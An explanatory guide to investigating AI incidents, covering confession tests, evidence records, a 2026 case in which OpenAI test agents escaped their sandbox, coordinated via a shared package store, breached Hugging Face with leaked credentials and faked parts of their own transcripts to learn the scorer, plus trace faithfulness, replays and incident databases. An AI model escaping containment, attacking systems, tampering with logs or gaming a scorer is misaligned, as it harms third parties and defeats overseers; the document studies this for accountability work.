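Two models that agree aren't independent sources, because they have read the same transcript and were trained on similar text. The assessor also shouldn't ask the second model to decide whether the first was honest, because a model that catches lies well may still accuse many truthful agents of lying. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a verified record to compare with a report. Qwen 72B identified every lying reporter but cleared the honest ones in only 42% to 62% of cases, depending on the scenario.

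An assessor can test a model's confession by accusing the model of a deletion that did not happen. The assessor copies the log up to the destructive command, substitutes a harmless command with a realistic result, and adds the owner's original accusation word for word. If the model still confesses, the accusation was enough to produce a confession.

The false version should show the model as much of the session as the real one did. If the deletion command was still in the context when the agent confessed, the test should show the harmless command and its result. If the app had already cut that part of the session, the test should leave it out too. A model may correct the accusation if it can see what happened, but otherwise it has little evidence beyond the owner's claim.

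### What a confession is worth

The false-accusation test makes it possible to calculate how much a confession should change the assessor's mind. Take 200 accusations, half of them true, so that the probability of a deletion is 50% before the model answers. If the model confesses in 80% of the true cases and 70% of the false ones, there will be 80 true confessions and 70 false ones. After a confession, the probability of a deletion is:

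80 / (80 + 70) = 53%

The confession raises the probability by about three percentage points. A failure to confess would be slightly more informative. It would occur in 20 true cases and 30 false ones, which would lower the probability to 40%.

The false confession rate largely determines the result. The table assumes throughout that the model confesses in 80% of the true cases. The false confession rates of 20% and 2.5% are the highest that Cooney and colleagues found for Llama and untrained Qwen models, but their questions were about hidden behaviours rather than deletions, so the results are only illustrations.

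| False accusations that produce a confession | Probability of a deletion after a confession | Probability of a deletion without a confession |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 97% | 17% |

An assessor would need about 290 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 70%, and the sessions should come from many different tasks. Detecting a difference between 80% and 2.5% would take far fewer sessions.

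Ten confessions in reply to the same accusation share a model, a transcript and any error that these produce, so the assessor should also treat them as one measurement of how that model responds to that accusation. If the assessor mistakenly counted them as independent, each would multiply the odds of a deletion by 80/70, and together they would raise its probability from 50% to 79%.

An assessor can usually check the action log to see whether a deletion happened, so the test is often more useful for examining the motive. The assessor can count how many of the false confessions contain "I panicked". If the phrase is as common in those as in confessions to real deletions, it is not evidence of why the agent deleted anything.

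## Reconstructing what an agent did from its records

An assessor who sets aside an agent's confession can still use records that existed before anyone asked the agent to explain its actions. The table lists these records from strongest to weakest evidence of what happened.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Log kept by another company, such as the one hosting the data | That a request arrived, when, and what it changed | It may identify the access token but not who used it or why |
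| Action log kept by the software around the agent | Which commands ran, and in what order | It may have gaps, and an agent with enough access may be able to alter it |
| Tool output | What the agent received before its next step | The tool may be wrong, or an agent may have faked the output |
| Messages between agents | What one agent passed to another | The content may be false, and one agent can use another's name |
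| Reasoning trace written before the act | The assumptions and plans the model wrote down | It may omit what really influenced the model |
| Self-explanation | Nothing by itself, though it can suggest where to look | The model may have made it up |

The order changes when an investigator asks why the agent acted, because an action log contains no reasons. The investigator then has to rely more on messages and reasoning traces.

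### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented agent incident so far began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a known software flaw and asks it to build a working attack on a practice target. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

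On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal store of software packages. They also used it to reach the internet, where they collected exposed login credentials. They used these credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. This match is strong evidence of the connection because the two companies had kept their records separately. OpenAI also had outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike,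 check its account of what the agents did on both networks (OpenAI, 2026).

Two reports appeared on August 26. OpenAI's has 37 pages and the outside review has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR and Redwood published the review jointly, so they count as one source.

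The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

The review is only partly independent. The three reviewers took no payment, and OpenAI didn't choose their conclusions. But OpenAI supplied the records, set the questions and the dates in scope, and could remove non-public information. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

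### What the reviewers could and couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw reasoning trace.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93 (95% confidence interval about 86% to 97%). For all but one of the others, they could identify a likely author among the agents in their set. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.) They conclude that agents in the set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%.

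This check had already exposed a serious gap in the first set of transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers, about 285 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the reviewers learned only after receiving it that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. Anyone who receives a folder of transcripts should run the same check against a record that nobody else selected for them.

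Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them. They did catch ordinary mistakes, such as one copy missing a large amount of data while making a chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

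The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR has argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reviewers are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. In a post reproduced by The Code, one investigator still claimed "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics.

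### Putting the records on one timeline

To compare several records, an investigator first converts all their times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and looks for an event that two of them share, such as a deletion request in both the action log and the hosting company's log. If the hosting company's log shows the request 40 seconds later than the action log does, the investigator subtracts 40 seconds from every time in the hosting company's log, then checks a second shared event to see whether the gap stays constant. The investigator can also order events that have no recorded time, because a command comes before its output and an agent can't read a message before another agent posts it.

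The Hugging Face transcripts had only approximate start and end times. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00, took 20 steps and saw 14:10, its fifth step would get the time 14:02:30. The estimate will be wrong if one of those steps took much longer than the rest.

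They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. In most places, an investigator could trust the order of two events an hour apart, but not ten seconds apart.

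When the records disagree, the kind of mismatch suggests what to check:

- A message with no matching action may mean that part of the transcript is missing. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose transcript had lost that period in a system reset. In its later trace, the agent mentions seeing its own messages without remembering that it had sent them.
- An action after the agent's transcript ends may come from a program it left running. A background program posted one sampled message about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. In other incidents, somebody else may have used the same access token.
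- An output that doesn't fit the command may be a fake. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden process had substituted another command. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain fakes of this kind. Those the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.
- A message under the wrong name may be a mistake or an impersonation. On July 13 an agent admitted posting as another by accident and setting off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have accepted a signature without checking it.

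The two published reports also disagree in places. OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials, but the reviewers mention two. The agent may have tested two before it found that the others worked, and the tool outputs from around the time of the discovery should settle the number. The reports give nearly the same time for the discovery, 09:41 on July 10 in OpenAI's and around 9:40 in the reviewers', but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both draw on OpenAI's records.

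A more important disagreement is about the faked outputs. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if those transcripts come from a different log, so an investigator should ask OpenAI which logs the graders and monitors read and compare them with the transcript for one of the 96 cases. For any agent, it matters whether the program that records its commands runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

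### Inferring why the agents attacked

Citing Hugging Face's account, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test answers. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its technical report. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

The reviewers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An AI analyst read the traces and labelled every motive it found, so one agent could have several. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The reviewers didn't have time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

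Other records support this conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that proves success on a task. Many of their messages and traces show that they kept searching because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. An agent that already had the code had little reason to steal it, but it might still have wanted a worked solution to copy.

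The competing accounts could also describe different moments. On July 9, the first agent to request Hugging Face credentials was interested in a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at a similar test. The 100 agents joined two days later, when others were already working on the attack.

It is easier to establish that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, the reviewers found that agents often wrote this down before continuing. One gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Across the whole set, the reviewers found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried. When an agent correctly stated the limits of its task before acting, that shows it had the information, whatever made it continue.

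### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace has two advantages over an explanation the model gives afterward. The model writes the trace before the result is known, and so before an angry owner can suggest a motive. The trace also becomes part of the context the model uses to generate its next command, so it can influence a deletion in a way that an explanation written afterward can't.

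But the model might have issued the same command anyway, or something absent from the trace may have influenced it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it shows the influences that shaped the answer. They test this by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a bias to the prompt. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. The biases reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but when the researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

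Those models predate the ones that developers train to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two of these reasoning models by asking each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit scoring errors on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six test environments they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

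These percentages overstate how unreliable traces are for investigating incidents, because a model in these experiments could copy a hinted answer without writing anything down. METR argued later in 2025 that traces are much more informative when a task is too complex to do without written reasoning. In its tests, models nearly always wrote out their use of a hint when they had to reason through it. A trace is therefore better evidence of a long plan than of the reason for one short command, since an agent coordinating an attack over several days has to write down much of its plan, while one that issues a single deletion command may not need to.

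The 2026 results are mixed. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a search for agents disguising their reasoning to fool it found none. OpenAI claims that its current trace monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. These findings also don't measure faithfulness, because nobody had planted a known influence. A search of traces can only find motives that the models wrote down.

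OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is less monitorable, meaning that its traces are less useful for detecting what the model is doing. Astra's traces may therefore reveal less to an investigator than those from July. The investigator may also have only a summary of the trace, because many products show customers that instead of the original.

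### Testing a cause by replay

A replay can test whether something in the record influenced the agent. The investigator restores the agent's context and working environment to their state just before the act, replacing any live systems with copies. The agent continues from that point many times, because the random choice of tokens can lead to a different command on each run. The investigator then changes one thing, repeats the runs and compares how often the act occurs.

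Suppose an agent deleted a database after receiving a misleading error message, and its trace included the sentence "this is only the test copy". An investigator runs three versions 200 times each. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version | Deletions in 200 runs | Rate | Reduction from the unchanged version (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 23% | |
| Error message corrected | 18 | 9% | 14 points (7 to 21) |
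| Sentence removed from the trace | 40 | 20% | 3 points (−5 to 11) |

The interval for the error message comes from the usual formula for a difference between two rates:

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) = 0.14 ± 0.07

The whole interval is above zero, so the error message probably made deletion more likely. The message accounts for (23 − 9) / 23, or 61%, of the deletions under the formula for the probability of causation, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 76%. The agent would still have deleted the database in 9% of runs without the message, so correcting it would not be enough to prevent deletion.

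Removing the sentence from the trace made little difference, even though that sentence looks like the obvious explanation. The interval includes a reduction of up to 11 points, so the investigator can't conclude that the sentence had no effect. The model may also have restated the same assumption in other words. The new traces would show whether it did.

Replays with few runs can easily miss a real effect. With 20 runs of each version, five deletions against two would give a difference of 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from −8 to 38. A low deletion rate also doesn't mean the original incident didn't happen. If the unchanged version deleted the database in 2% of runs, the original deletion may have been one of those rare cases.

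The rate also depends on where the replay starts. A replay that starts one step before the deletion will probably produce a high rate, because the earlier steps have already led the agent to that point. Restarting at several points can show where the risk rose. If the rate is 2% at the beginning of the session, 3% an hour later and 23% just after the error message, the investigator knows to study the few minutes around that message.

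A replay could help settle the dispute about motive in the Hugging Face case. The investigator would restore agents to the moment before they joined the attack and truthfully tell half of them that the scorer would not read their transcripts. If far fewer agents in that half joined, worry about the scorer was probably an important cause. But the reviewers could not query the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, restricted access, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Keeping such a model available under strict controls would make this experiment possible.

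In a related test after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of one of OpenAI's products. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs. Its report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding tool, in another. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the result can't show which one helped. If the original rate was 50%, a 100-fold drop would bring it to 0.5%, and ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 600 runs without an attack.

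### When a replay misleads

If a replay uses a different model from the original run, it tests only the replacement. This is true even when the two are versions with the same name, as successive versions of GPT-4o had. The Hugging Face reviewers had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the attacking agents ran on an internal model, and Sol's behaviour would be weak evidence about that model.

The environment can also differ. If the investigator only plays back recorded outputs, the agent gets the wrong result as soon as it issues a command that isn't in the record. A working copy of the system avoids this, but files, permissions and outside websites may have changed since the incident. If several agents were involved, the investigator also has to restore the messages they exchanged and make sure the other agents can respond. An agent restored alone may not join an attack that it originally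 joined alongside hundreds of others.

A model may also detect that it is in a test. It might then avoid a deletion it would have carried out on a customer's system, or take a risk because it treats the data as fake. Searching the new traces for words such as "test" and "sandbox" will find only the cases where the model writes that it may be in a test. The investigator can also compare a realistic copy with an obviously artificial one. If the deletion rates differ greatly, the result depends on how real the system looks, and the rate in the copy may not apply to the original incident.

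## Using incident databases without being misled

An assessor who can't get an action log or run a replay will often look the case up in an incident database. Four public catalogues cover many of the chatbot and agent cases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, MIT's AI incident tracker, and the AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) repository. The Human Line Project, the support group that helped Moore and colleagues find participants, also collects testimony from users and families.

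| Collection | Who can add a case | Who decides what goes in | What it covers | How it classifies mental-health harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, through a form | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Psychological harm counts, and editors tag the groups affected |
| OECD monitor | A news feed supplies the cases | Language models | Actual harm ("incidents") and events that could plausibly lead to it ("hazards") | "Psychological" is one of several harm types |
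| AIAAIC | Anyone, through a form that asks for a real name | Reviewers, who follow a user guide | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Its taxonomy has a category for psychological harm |
| MIT tracker | Nobody, because it reuses the AI Incident Database's reports | A language model classifies them | The same cases | By type of risk, with severity rated across ten categories of harm |
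| Human Line Project | People who report harm from chatbots, and their relatives | The project itself | Personal testimony about emotional harm | The whole collection concerns it, but testimony is not a diagnosis |

### How people and models write the entries

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident is an editor's short summary of one event, with all the reports about it attached. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. This resembles the but-for test in a lawsuit, but editors answer it from public documents, as part of a "60-Second Check". An incident entry therefore means that an editor found the system's role plausible, and it shouldn't be read as proof.

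The editors don't investigate cases themselves. They prefer official documents and court filings to news reports, and news reports to social media posts. A complaint is a court filing, so one side's allegations can rank above news reports. To account for this, editors following the guide write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending or after a settlement without an admission, but they state directly what a company has admitted or a court has found. So when a title in this database lacks the word, that suggests the claim is more than an allegation.

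When new facts emerge, editors attach another report. They rewrite the summary only if the facts change the essential event, the harm or the AI system's role. Under the guide, they should correct errors openly and consider reclassifying or removing an incident if nobody can still support the claim that AI was involved.

The definition of near harm leaves out some events that matter for safety. When an agent starts to delete a database, the event would count as a near harm under the guide's rule if an engineer happens to cut the power, but usually not if the agent's own safeguard stops the deletion. Readers therefore can't use the incident database to work out how often safeguards succeed.

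The OECD's monitor works very differently. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, describes an automatic process:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. It passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. One OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
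3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and harm types from three articles, which the system chooses by the ranking of their outlets.
4. The system finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The OECD also says it doesn't verify the articles. Models write the text of each entry when the monitor adds it, and no later step revises it. The process has no rule for marking allegations, so the word "alleged" appears only if the model keeps it. The OECD was developing a way for people to submit cases directly.

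MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* reports that the tool stores a short justification for each label that users can check, but still misclassifies some incidents.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. That may be why it collects controversies as well as incidents. In its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, it invites both cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, so an entry may involve no injury. AIAAIC treats submissions as confidential, which protects people who report their employers, but readers may not know whether the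 person who submitted a case had a stake in it.

### The OECD entry on Replit

On November 24, 2026, the OECD incident monitor's entry on the Replit deletion still attributed "permanent data loss" to the agent, 16 months after Jason Lemkin recovered his data. The phrase was in the machine-written explanation of why the monitor labelled the event an incident. The summary above it mentioned "significant data loss" but not the recovery.

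The monitor's method explains why nobody fixed the error, but not why it arose. The recovery was already public when most outlets covered the story, so either the entry's source articles omitted the recovery or the model did.

The summary also says the agent invented data "to cover up the error", although Lemkin had complained about fake data before the deletion. The harm types, "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", are easier to defend because the deletion did disrupt his work. But a researcher who filters the monitor for property damage will find this case alongside cases where companies permanently lost their data, and the coding doesn't distinguish between them.

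The entry is labelled "AI generated", so readers know to check the text but not which parts are wrong. It is still a reasonable place to find articles about the case, but Lemkin's posts and Replit's statement are better sources for the extent of the loss.

### One death in two databases

Adam Raine's death has one entry in the AI Incident Database and at least four in the OECD's monitor. The table compares the AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1192* (2025), with two of the OECD entries, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025).

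| | AI Incident Database | OECD, first entry | OECD, November entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 11, 2025, when he died | August 27, 2025, the day after his parents sued | November 25, 2025, when OpenAI answered the suit |
| Type of harm or risk | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | "Physical (death)" and "Psychological" | "Physical (death)" |
| Who came to harm | Adam, his family, minors and several groups of chatbot users | Children | Children and consumers |
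| How it treats the claims against ChatGPT | "Allegedly" or "reportedly" in nearly every sentence | As allegations | As allegations in the summary, as fact in the explanation |
| Attached articles | 8 in July 2026 | Dozens | Dozens |

The November entry's title suggests a new lawsuit, but the parents had sued in August. The entry was probably created because OpenAI answered the lawsuit long after the four-day window. Someone searching for psychological harm would find the August entry but not the November one, although both concern the same death.

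The other two entries have further problems. OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) combines Adam's death with another teenager's. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) drops the word "alleged" and states that Adam died after ChatGPT gave him "information and encouragement related to self-harm". No court had ruled on that claim by April 2026. The wording changed because the entry was based on new articles and a new machine summary, but someone reading the entries in order might think the claim had since been proved.

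The November entry shows how unstable the coding of individual articles is. The model labelled most reports of OpenAI's denial as an incident, but it labelled a Japanese report of the same denial as background information because the lawsuit didn't establish that ChatGPT had caused the harm. The entry also includes an article about retailers changing their holiday advertising.

The AI Incident Database's entry is more careful but also has weaknesses. Its eight reports include the same BBC story from two web addresses and a Washington Post article about another family's daughter. The summary uses the phrase "Transcripts reportedly show", which could suggest that reporters had read the full transcript. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), the first article on the list, reports that the parents declined to share it, and the messages the article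 quotes were in the complaint.

The entry also includes a machine classification, based on MIT's taxonomy, that lists the intent as "Unintentional". The parents allege deliberate design choices, and OpenAI blames misuse. The classification doesn't settle that dispute, and nobody should cite it as if it did. The entry lists GPT-4o and ChatGPT among the system's developers and deployers. Under the database's current guide, editors should list products separately from the companies behind them. Correcting this would change a count of incidents by developer.

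### Why a count is not a rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of users or hours of use. If entries about chatbots double while the number of users triples, the rate of reported harm falls by a third. Stanford University's AI Index used the AI Incident Database to report 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That increase could reflect more harm, more users, more journalists writing about AI or more work by the database's editors.

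The number of articles is an even worse measure of harm. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports about a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016. It has eight about Adam Raine's death and had one about the suicide of a 23-year-old Texan who used ChatGPT. The robot story is older and stranger, and was probably easier to report.

Collection methods also change. According to a history of the AI Incident Database, people built part of the early collection by searching Google and opening promising links on the first three pages of results, so they could have missed events that appeared only on later pages. The OECD replaced its whole method in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier version, which used traditional machine learning and scored how negative the first five sentences of each article were. The OECD has been reclassifying older cases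 with the new method, so a chart downloaded before it finishes may show a jump in incidents caused only by the change in method.

Many cases never reach a database because the family keeps them private or never learns about the chats. Laura Reiley's 29-year-old daughter died by suicide in February 2025. According to the Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), Reiley and her daughter's best friend searched the phone, voice memos and journals without thinking of ChatGPT. The friend found the conversations on a laptop five months after the death. Reiley did not plan to sue, so reporters had no complaint to find, but she is a journalist and made the story public. Other bereaved or worried relatives then contacted her about their own experiences with ChatGPT.

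Suppose relatives find the chats in half of such cases, a fifth of those families go public, and the press covers half of the families who do. Then only 5% of cases would reach a database that relies on news reports, so 20 entries would correspond to 400 cases. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The available totals are rough, and each needs a date:

- **AI Incident Database:** *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The Raine entry, from August 2025, is number 1192, but the highest number can overstate the total because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.
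- **OECD monitor:** the methodology gives about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Over a year, that is either 3,650 or 10,950.
- **AIAAIC:** AIAAIC publishes its list as a spreadsheet that anyone can copy, so a user can count the rows and write down the date.
- **MIT tracker:** it adds no cases of its own, so nobody should add its total to the AI Incident Database's.
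- **Human Line Project:** Chandra and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the project had documented almost 300 cases. They took the figure from a 2025 press report.

The last number comes through two intermediaries, and readers can't tell from the total alone how the project defines a case, whether it checks chat logs, or how it counts reports from two relatives about the same person. The number is good evidence that many people believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, but it doesn't establish how many of them are right.

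### Estimating what two lists both miss

Researchers can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed with the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and check how many of the next catch have marks. For incidents, the equivalent check is how many of one database's entries also appear in the other.

Suppose one database has 120 cases and another has 80, and 40 cases are in both. The second database therefore found 40 of the first one's 120 cases, or a third. If it also found a third of all cases, its 80 entries are a third of the total:

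estimated total = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Together the two lists contain 160 different cases (120 + 80 − 40), so about 80 of the estimated 240 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions held, the 95% confidence interval for the total would be about 200 to 280.

The main assumption behind estimating a total from the overlap between two lists is that a case in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This assumption fails for incident databases because they rely on the same news. Suppose there are 400 cases in total, 50 of them famous. Each database finds 40 of the famous cases, so they should share about 32 of them (50 × 0.8 × 0.8). Of the other 350, the first database finds 80 and the second finds 40, with about nine in common. The lists then have 120 and 80 cases and share about 41, which gives an estimate of 234 (120 × 80 ÷ 41) instead of 400.

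The estimate also can't include cases that neither database could have found. If another 1,000 families were affected but never spoke to a reporter, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the result is at best an estimate of how many cases reached the press.

Other errors raise the estimate. If the assessor misses ten of the 40 shared cases because the two lists give them different titles and dates, the estimate rises to 320 (120 × 80 / 30). Duplicates in one list have a similar effect. If the second list's 80 entries include 20 repeats of cases that the first list lacks, it has only 60 distinct cases, and the estimate should be 180 instead of 240. An assessor therefore has to merge duplicates, such as the four OECD entries on Adam Raine, before comparing lists.

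The choice of lists matters more than the arithmetic. Comparing the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker would produce a complete overlap and the absurd conclusion that no incidents are missing. A better comparison would be between a news-based database and hospital records or a survey, because people can appear in those without press coverage. A support group's list will overlap too little with the news if the families who join tend to avoid the press, and the estimate of missing incidents will then be too high.

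### What research on the databases has found

Most published research on these databases examines how well they describe known cases, which is easier than counting unknown ones. *Why We Need to Know More* compared what different catalogues recorded in 2022. The AI Incident Database had fields for an incident's start and end, while AIAAIC recorded only the year. An assessor matching the two lists would therefore have to rely on names and descriptions, and would be more likely to miss matches.

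*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable when editors index incidents. Repeated events are difficult to count. If a chatbot gives the same harmful advice to 50 people, editors could create 50 incidents, or one incident with 49 variants, the database's term for similar events with the same system, cause and harm. Separate entries preserve more detail, but they take much more time and make the count 50 times as large.

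The OECD has studied its own data more cautiously than many people who cite it. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares can show that coverage has shifted from one theme to another, but not whether either kind of harm has become more or less common, because a theme's share also falls when journalists write more about other themes.

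Nobody has a good measurement of how many chatbot harms go unreported. The closest comparison is with side effects of medicines, for which many countries have had official reporting systems for decades. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. That percentage can't be applied to chatbots, but AI databases receive less information than drug regulators, who get reports from doctors and manufacturers. For example, the 38 Danish patients possibly harmed by chatbot use were found through hospital notes, which the OECD's news feed doesn't include.

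### Proper and improper uses

| A database is useful for | It can't support |
|---|---|
| Finding the complaint, the company's reply and the first articles about a case | Citing the entry as proof of what a chatbot wrote or an agent did |
| Finding earlier cases that resemble a new one | Concluding that a failure is new because no entry matches it |
| Collecting the ways agents have destroyed data, so that engineers can test against them | Estimating how often agents destroy data |
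| Studying which harms the press covers and how editors describe them | Claiming that a harm is becoming more common |
| Counting distinct events under a written definition, after removing duplicates | Ranking companies by safety without knowing how much people use their products |

Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to cite both the incident page and the underlying reports. A citation should also give the date of the database copy used, because editors can merge entries and change totals even when no new incident has occurred. An accurate sentence about the Replit case would be: "As of November 24, 2026, the OECD's monitor lists the deletion as an incident, but its explanation wrongly describes the data loss as permanent."

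Someone who adds a case should first search the database for the company, the product and the people involved. If the event already has an entry, a new article belongs there as another report. The submission should give the date of the harm, not of the article, and link to the earliest document that supports each claim. If the owner has recovered the lost data, the first sentence should include that, because many readers and some language models won't read past it.

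## Deciding what chatbots and agents should log

Many of the disputes in the Raine, Replit and PocketOS cases continue because a record is missing or private. A company can't create a missing record after a death or a deletion, so it has to choose in advance what its software will log. It can do this by listing the questions an investigator is likely to ask and working out which records would be needed to answer each one.

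### Records for a chatbot

The stored messages show what each side wrote. To answer other questions, the app has to save more with every reply.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote this reply? | The exact version, and the settings that control randomness |
| What instructions did it have? | The system prompt and the user's custom instructions at that moment |
| What did it have about the user's past? | The memory text that the app inserted for that reply |
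| Did a safety filter react, and what followed? | The filter's version, its score, the time it ran, and any action by software or staff |
| Did the user reject other answers? | Every edited message and regenerated reply, and which one the app displayed |
| How long did the user spend there? | The time of each message, and when the user opened and closed the app |

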